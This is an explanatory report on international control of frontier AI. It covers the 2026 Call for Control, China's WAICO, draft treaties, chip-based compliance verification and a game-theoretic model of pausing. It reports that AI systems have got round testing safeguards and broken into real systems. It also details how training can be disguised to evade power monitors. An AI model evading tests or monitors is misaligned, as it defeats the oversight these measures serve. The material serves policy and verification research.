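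### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments that don't want to wait for everyone can form a club. They choose their own members, usually decide by consensus, and share secrets only as far as they trust each other. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. That board coordinates financial rules among the big economies, including China and the United States, but it has no founding treaty and cannot compel anyone to follow the rules. The Bank for International Settlements pays most of its costs.

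Clubs can form quickly. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that Carney replied within ten minutes to a text message about a joint initiative on AI: "Of course. We're in." Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the result on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is a political declaration. The signatories warn that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and insist that AI must remain under human control. The official text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

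1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and be more transparent, partly by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation they can trust.
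3. UN member states should build on the international mechanisms that already exist and explore founding an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The proposed institution would therefore cover three of the six jobs in the table. The second request touches on assessing the science and sharing the benefits, but assigns both jobs to governments and regional organisations. The text does not cover disputes.

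The wording is cautious, since a call to "explore creating" an institution falls well short of a call to create one. The first request is also odd, because it asks companies for mandatory tests, which only governments can impose on an unwilling company. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not specify the capability thresholds either. This matters a lot for the emergency role, because before any meeting could take place, somebody would have to define a threshold, test models against it, and have the right to see the results.

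Press counts of the signatories differ, partly because leaders kept joining. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the official number at launch as 22 leaders from 20 countries. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A version that the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

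The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing at launch. Most of the world's frontier laboratories are in the United States and China. The signatories can regulate what companies sell in their markets, which is a serious power for the EU, but they cannot give inspectors access to American or Chinese data centres.

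Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also quotes him on the need to keep looking for practical ways to bring in more countries. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. The two approaches are compatible, and enforcing existing laws is quicker, but prosecutors usually act after the damage is done and only against companies within their jurisdiction.

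A second club text followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, with tests covering malicious use and loss of control. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) adds that participants pledged to share warnings about serious incidents. Britain and Japan, which had missed the September launch, joined the Paris meeting. Britain also plans to raise AI when it chairs the G20 in 2027. This may be the most useful step, because the G20 includes both the United States and China.

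### China's alternative

China has gone further than anyone else in founding an actual organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more states joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The 37 include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and 13 African countries, but no EU members. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call, so at least some governments don't feel they have to choose between the two.

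A council of all members will run WAICO with the help of a secretariat. Magliveras explains that two thirds of the members make a quorum. They must try for consensus, but if every effort fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 29 original signatories were members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is just short of two thirds of 20.) But the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so two countries could at first make a quorum and take decisions on their own.

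WAICO's members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. WAICO can also take money from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's work. That safeguard may be hard to apply if the donor is an AI company with an interest in the standards WAICO promotes.

WAICO will mostly work to spread AI. It will train people, match countries that need AI with those that supply it, encourage open-source work and align technical standards. It covers only civilian AI, and Magliveras does not list inspections among its functions. It could therefore plausibly help share AI's benefits but is poorly suited to restraining anyone. SESEC notes that most members have limited AI capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt China's.

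### Who would decide under the two draft treaties

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the agreement by Scher and colleagues would give an international body much more to do than the Call or WAICO would. Because the two proposals have almost the same technical rules, their different governing organs are easy to compare.

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency structured much like the body that polices the chemical weapons ban. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, would set policy and adopt the budget. It would also elect ten members of a 15-seat executive council for two-year terms, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats. The executive council would appoint, by a two-thirds vote, a director-general to run the technical staff for a four-year term, renewable once.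 Parties would pay according to a version of the UN scale of assessments with a floor and a ceiling, and could add voluntary contributions for work such as alignment research.

The permanent members would get seats but no vetoes. Ten council members would make a quorum, and six of those ten could settle most questions, so a decision could pass even if the United States and China both voted against it. The United States already sits without a veto on the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sets some precedent. But the stakes there are lower, because the US military had largely lost interest in chemical weapons by the time it gave them up, while American officials are still interested in AI.

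The draft handles the problem of outdated compute caps well. If waiting would be a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the FLOP limits, the size at which computer clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If council members couldn't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide.

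Scher and colleagues instead assume that the United States and China, the two governments with the most power over AI, will not let others outvote them. In their proposed agreement, these two countries are the first members of the executive council and can add other states with significant power or special leverage over AI development. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and verification. Each of the two countries also keeps its own independent means of verification, so neither has to rely on an international official's word. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve a change.

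A council of two equals works only while the two get along, because neither side can outvote the other and any serious disagreement ends in deadlock. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a similar arrangement from 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials privately discussed compliance with their arms treaties. The commission resolved a number of smaller questions. But in the 1980s it could not settle an American accusation that the Soviets were building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, when relations had improved for other reasons.

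### A body for everyone or a deal between two powers

Supporters of a universal body usually begin with fairness. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said at WAICO's launch, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Balakrishnan argued for the UN as the only top-level institution to which every state belongs. People in Nairobi would suffer from a rogue American model as much as people in Boston would, but people in Nairobi cannot vote in American elections.

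Even supporters of a two-power deal should accept a more practical argument for including other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other governments also control parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands, whose prime minister signed the Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. An agreement that gave such countries no role would lose some of its best tools.

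The best argument for a two-power deal is that nothing else would restrain the leading laboratories. A UN convention with 190 parties but without the United States would not cover most frontier development. Two governments can also share sensitive information that neither would give to a large group of diplomats, and they can quickly change a number in the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow if those two lead, either to gain security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, under pressure from sanctions. I expect some of those countries to resent this, especially those that China has just invited to help govern AI through WAICO.

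China's government says it wants the universal version. At a Security Council meeting in September, Ambassador Fu Cong called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and said the UN had an important role, according to The Irish Times. If that means the consensus rule, China could block anything it disliked, so it risks little by taking this position. China did not sign the Call at launch, and at the Washington summit later that week President Xi Jinping did not agree to slow AI development. The Brussels Times suggests that China is acting out of self-interest. China is closing the gap with the United States in models and adding electricity much faster, so a ceiling now would stop it just as those advantages began to matter, the paper argues.

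The US government opposes global regulation outright. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, having made much the same argument to the Security Council a year earlier. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan supports cooperation among like-minded countries. But Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the administration also complains in the plan that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies.

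Some of this is reasonable. A regulator in which most members have no AI industry could easily impose burdens that those members don't bear, and China does try to shape technical standards, as many governments do. But the president's main objection applies just as much to a deal with China alone. After the summit, whose only result on AI was a line for reporting incidents, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." For now, the White House wants neither a universal body nor a two-power deal, so the choice between them mostly divides people outside it.

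People who have no interest in protecting an American lead also worry about a strong agency. Under the book's draft, the agency could order a training run to pause and demand copies of any model it monitored, including the finished version. Its staff would have to protect those copies and keep what they learned secret unless a party broke the treaty. But the agency would still hold models from around the world, and spies or an ambitious director-general would have strong reasons to want them. The 30-day limit on emergency changes and the council's power to dismiss the director-general would help restrain an official who overreached, but would help less if a majority of the council wanted to misuse the agency.

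Giving the agency a narrow job is probably a better response to this danger than creating a two-power council or leaving AI unregulated. For instance, inspectors could examine a model on its developer's premises without taking a copy, and one body could report violations while another decided what to do about them. Neither alternative would remove the danger, because a council would put the same authority in Washington and Beijing, and without regulation a few companies might hold the power instead.

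Nuclear diplomacy offers a possible compromise between the two sides. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own arsenals, the world's largest, while the IAEA worked with a much wider membership under separate treaties. For AI, the United States and China could set the limits on frontier training, and a broader organisation could handle standards, scientific advice, access to the technology and inspections elsewhere. The broader organisation could come first. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it its main inspection work, and the treaty's drafters benefited from having an agency ready. The signatories of the Call could start building a similar body for AI now, but they would have to begin without the United States or China, whereas both Cold War superpowers helped to found the IAEA.

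## How compliance could be checked

Governments that distrust each other will want evidence before they rely on these promises. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether parties meet their obligations. For AI, it mostly means monitoring chips, because ideas and data leave little physical trace.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides compliance checking into three tasks: keeping declared facilities within the rules, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared computing capacity. For each task, the paper looks for the "enforcement breaking point", the facility size below which known methods stop working. An agreement's rules would apply above a certain amount of compute, called the compute threshold. Better algorithms would force states to keep lowering this threshold, so inspectors would have to deal with smaller and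 smaller sites.

### Keeping declared facilities within the rules

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 50,000 chips and says it only runs existing models for customers there, which engineers call inference. Inspectors have to confirm that nobody is also training a new model. They have several possible tools, and most are unfinished:

| Tool | What it can show | What it could expose | Status in late 2026 |
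|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | The declared chips are present and nobody has moved them | The site's layout, equipment and scale | Usable now |
| Power measurement | Whether a chip is training, running a model or doing other work | The timing of work, possibly details of the model | Tested on single chips |
| Network taps | Whether declared work explains the data going in and out | Little, if inspectors receive only fingerprints of the data | Design only |
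| On-chip mechanisms | How much computing a chip did, and with which software | Anything from one number to everything, depending on the design | Some parts exist, but no version fit for a treaty |
| Rerunning training | Whether a training run happened as declared | Code, data and the model itself | Tested on small models |

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests protecting trade secrets by letting inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Inspectors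 also need instruments, because they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

The most developed instrument measures electric current. To train a model, a chip runs it forwards on some data, works backwards to calculate how each internal number contributed to the error, and then updates the numbers. Inference needs only the forward pass. During the update, the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its power use dips briefly in every training step.

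In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of language models and other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. Without earlier examples of these disguises, the software detected three of them at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a dip in the signal raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would hinder even a developer who evaded detection.

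A treaty body could not count on anticipating every way to disguise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this problem by recording a chip's supply current during permitted work and flagging anything that looks different. In a day of test recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

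The reference recording must also be complete and honestly made. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings used to set the alarm level included idle time, but those used to teach the monitor what was normal did not. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, which might have revealed the problem. Inspectors can catch this mistake by doing a known training run and checking that the alarm goes off, though Kimpson found that this check does not expose every corrupted recording.

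Both experiments used a single chip and a probe that somebody has to attach by hand. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores a much less intrusive option, an external power meter for a whole data centre, but it uses simulated power data. The method in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) needs no probe because it uses readings that chips already report. It reached about 98% accuracy overall and 43% against the hardest disguise. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could make them up.

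A sensitive probe could also be used for spying. Researchers have used physical measurements to reconstruct a model's design and even its weights, the internal numbers that training produces. An inspected party would therefore want the probe to measure as coarsely as possible. Coarser measurements can still work, since Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy barely changed when they cut the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256.

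Network connections could also be used to limit or check what a facility does. Training with the methods of 2025 needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could restrict a facility to inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data that passes, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data and cannot practically be turned back into them. Inspectors receive only the hashes. They later pick some at random, and the company has to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the hashes and the declared work without showing them to the inspectors.

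Inspectors can detect false records by checking a small random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k records at random catches at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching one, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard for a company to get the results of training a forbidden model out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the training itself. It also relies on physical inspection to confirm that the results have no other way out, such as an unlisted cable.

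Chips could also produce evidence of how they are used. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and has a protected area that can sign statements about the software it is running. With a more secure version, a company might prove that a run stayed under the cap without showing anyone its code. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Engineers built the existing counters for debugging, and the protected areas did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, so they could not be used to check frontier training. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, plus another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about existing chips and think owners could retrofit them in one to two years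 once the technology was ready.

Each side would also have to trust hardware that the other designed or possesses. Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip has a back door, and American officials might suspect that Chinese engineers have altered it. Ansari argues, sensibly, that nobody should expect tamper-proof chips. It is enough if tampering leaves evidence and is too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. Some designs would also let an outside authority switch chips off remotely, and many governments would refuse to give a foreign power that control.

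The last tool checks a training run after the event:

1. During training, the company regularly saves the model's weights and a record of the data it used. It gives inspectors hashes of both, so it can't change them later.
2. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random.
3. A computer cluster that both sides trust starts from the saved weights, repeats the training for each stretch, and compares the result with the next saved weights.

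The comparison in the third step is difficult because chips round off numbers as they calculate, and small differences in hardware or in the order of operations change the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, and the differences grow over a long run. Inspectors therefore have to allow a margin of error, which a cheat could exploit. *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing the adjustments computed during training instead of only the weights at the end of each stretch. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the rerun altogether, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

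In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a version of the rerun method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and found that it added little work for the trainer. Frontier models are far larger, and according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), neither statistical comparison of reruns nor proof from the hardware yet exists at that scale. Rerunning also requires a company's most sensitive material, so the cluster has to be in a neutral location.

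Rerunning a declared computation only shows that it was reported accurately. To check whether the chips did anything else, inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with the total estimated from power meters. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend building six largely independent layers of checks, each of which should eventually be able to expose a violation alone: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research progresses substantially.

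Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect this task to stay manageable even with a low threshold, because inspectors already know where the chips are. If nobody can establish what a facility is doing, its power can be cut. This is technically sound, but a government whose banks and hospitals depend on those chips would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors demand a shutdown.

### Bringing every new chip under monitoring

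Making advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. ASML makes the machines that print the circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces around 90% of the most advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that high-speed memory. Inspectors could therefore start at a small number of factories and follow each chip through testing, packaging and assembly until it reaches a declared facility.

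Scher and colleagues propose that parties give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and halt production at factories that inspectors cannot monitor. They note that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have much more high-speed memory and special parts for multiplying matrices. Arms inspectors did similar work under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, they were allowed to stay outside former missile factories, weigh large vehicles as they left, and in some cases X-ray them.

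After delivery, a chip could help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is doing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as new but not invasive, and points out that the United States could test it on exported chips long before any treaty.

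Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking would work today and would still work fairly well if the threshold fell. If it fell far enough, simpler factories could make chips that mattered, but a secret factory would still be easier to find than the small cluster it supplied. The bigger danger is that the industry spreads out. China is building its own supply chain, and Ansari warns that the industry may stay concentrated only about as long as it takes to develop and install secure on-chip mechanisms.

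Inspections also pose a political problem, because TSMC's most important factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. A two-power agreement would presumably send Chinese inspectors there. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

### Finding capacity that was never declared

Tracking new chips does not cover the millions that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has searched public records and satellite images for these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. It identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, and attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and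 unknown owners.

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, and an intelligence agency could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. But investigators might learn who owns a chip without learning where it is.

Satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 H100s need. Even this number rests on one small test, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The limit makes physical sense, because what gives a data centre away is its cooling equipment:

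| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Estimated data centres of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Unknown, but under 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, although smelters and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads. A load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

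This task is therefore the first to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. A site with 10,000 H100s, at the realistic speed assumed earlier, could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, satellites could therefore find nearly every site capable of exceeding the cap with a year of computing. The cap in the MIRI draft is a hundred times lower, and a site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to find reliably, would reach it in a month. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10^27 FLOP. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, that cap would have to fall to 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years to give the same protection.

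Scher and colleagues seem to accept this. They expect that sites with 100,000 chips will be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. They think detection may become quite difficult below 100 chips, but their limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 chips.

For smaller sites, inspectors would depend on sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers. A party could then ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the executive council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. This is a serious flaw in a system meant for two rivals. The chemical weapons treaty gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no state has ever requested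 one.

Inspectors may not have to find every chip to deter a state from cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much monitoring deterrence would require, and whether cooperation would be worth that much monitoring.

### Checking limits on research

Limits on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up to the MIRI draft by its lead author, lists 28 measures that might help. They have to work against secret government projects, well-known AI companies, and academics who ignore the limits.

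Experiments are the most visible part of research, but many are small. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would monitor, so a lot of useful research could legally go unmonitored.

Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at scale, which takes the kind of cluster that inspectors would be watching. Scher therefore emphasizes reviewing the code of training runs in monitored facilities. If the code contained an important method that nobody had published before the ban, somebody had probably broken the rules. Software could do the review and pass only the suspicious parts to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to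 be sure that the software checked all the code and that nobody could trick it. The review also can't catch a state that uses its new method only in a secret data centre.

Inspectors could also interview the researchers most able to advance frontier AI, as chemical weapons inspectors already interview staff at the plants they visit. An official from the researcher's own country could be present to prevent abuse. An interview might reveal an inconsistency, or a specialist who can't explain what they have been doing for the past two years. However, some people lie well, and polygraph tests are little help. The CIA requires its staff to take them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

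Embedded auditors would work full time inside the organisations most likely to break the rules. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. A resident at an AI company would get to know the staff and notice signs that power monitoring would miss, such as a team that stopped talking about its work. Auditors would also learn many secrets, and would have to judge whether unfamiliar mathematics was banned research. They would not help against projects that inspectors don't know exist.

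Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work the most effective ways to detect secret projects. The US financial regulator pays people who report fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, together with asylum for the whistleblower's family. This would be cheap and quick to set up, and it might deter a government from starting a project that needed hundreds of people to keep quiet. It would work less well against a project with a small, loyal staff, and inspectors could not treat a lack of reports as proof that no secret project existed.

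All these measures assume that humans do the research. A secret project in which AI systems did most of the work would have fewer people who could be interviewed or might report it. It would still need chips, and Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest part of checking research as well. However, inspectors can monitor AI systems much more closely than they could ethically monitor people. On declared chips, software could scan what users ask models to do and flag banned research, much as companies already look for misuse.

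To limit abuse of these powers, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That might restrain foreign inspectors, but it would offer less protection to a scientist whose own government used the agreement as an excuse for surveillance.

### Which nuclear inspection methods carry over

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium and plutonium, because a project needs them and few places can make them. The comparison works well for the routine parts of inspection. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has put over 23,000 seals on equipment and material, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Inspectors could watch, seal and count racks of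 chips in much the same way.

Compliance is harder to check for AI systems than for nuclear material. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium, test its enrichment, and notice if some is missing. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, the capabilities of an AI system have no equivalent physical quantity. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface and find particles that reveal past work with enriched uranium, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks like any other chip. By then, somebody may have copied the model to another country. Inspectors therefore have to catch the training as it happens or rely on records that the operator can't alter.

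The same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Missile inspectors faced a milder version of this problem, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Measuring the power that chips use is an attempt to find a similar signature for AI training, but a chip can change its work from one second to the next, and a missile could not change its number of warheads that quickly.

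Two rivals that wanted to limit AI training would also need inspectors or trusted instruments inside each other's data centres from the beginning. Belfield recalls that the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the first arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. Satellites could count missile silos, which were most of what those agreements limited. They can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing.

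## When it pays rival states to comply

Even good inspections would leave some doubt about what a rival's chips are computing, so a government considering a pause has to decide how much doubt to accept. That depends mostly on how much the rival could gain by cheating and how long the government would have to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled this choice for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The model's numbers are illustrative, but it shows why a pause might hold at first and collapse later, even if neither side cheats.

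### The fear of handing over the lead

Many people who want AI development to slow down still oppose one country slowing down alone, because a rival could take the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for it. According to Fudan University's summary of a 2026 Anthropic report, a laboratory that stopped alone would also fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims.

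In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive tried to address the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies in democracies agree to slow down, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows. He thought this could be done without giving up the American lead. He also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

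China's commerce ministry rejected the essay, and the state newspaper China Daily described the plan as an attempt to blunt China's advance. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," the newspaper wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. This reaction was predictable, because if a proposal for restraint also aims to preserve one side's lead, the other side will see it as a way for its rival to win.

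In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination. These questions matter when designing an agreement because if a temporary lead is worth little, neither side gains much by cheating.

In Gan's model, a lead lasts longer than the follower's initial speed would suggest. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or copying the leader's methods. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because less remains to copy. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.2% of the remaining gap. At first it gains 16.6 points a month, fast enough to close the gap in six months. But it gains only 4.7 points a month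 once 10 points remain, so closing the whole gap takes 12 months, even if the leader has stopped completely.

The follower catches up in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where G is the gap, a is the follower's own research speed per month, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 81% is calculated from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured it.

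The leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months. Gan estimates that if the leader spent that year on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 80% in a full-speed race to 29%. A joint pause of the same length would lower it to 27%, so the rival's cooperation adds little in the first year and helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. The chance falls to 7% with a joint pause of 24 months and 2.3% with one of 36 months. However, these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has AI that beats top human scientists in every field. If the other country's programme carries on after that, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

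The leader could also try to lengthen its lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Gan's results suggest that keeping methods secret could matter about as much. A 10% cut in either the follower's own research or the diffusion of methods to it adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time, though the model leaves out what each cut would take to achieve.

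### The four payoffs and the two conditions

The model has four possible outcomes for each country:

| Outcome for the country | Symbol | Baseline payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the rival does not respond | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

To get these payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless only one of them advances. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

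The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. If the rival pauses, the payoff is 3.2 for advancing and 2.5 for pausing. If the rival advances, the payoffs are 1.0 and 0.6. Without monitoring, both countries advance and get 1.0 each, instead of the 2.5 each would get if both paused.

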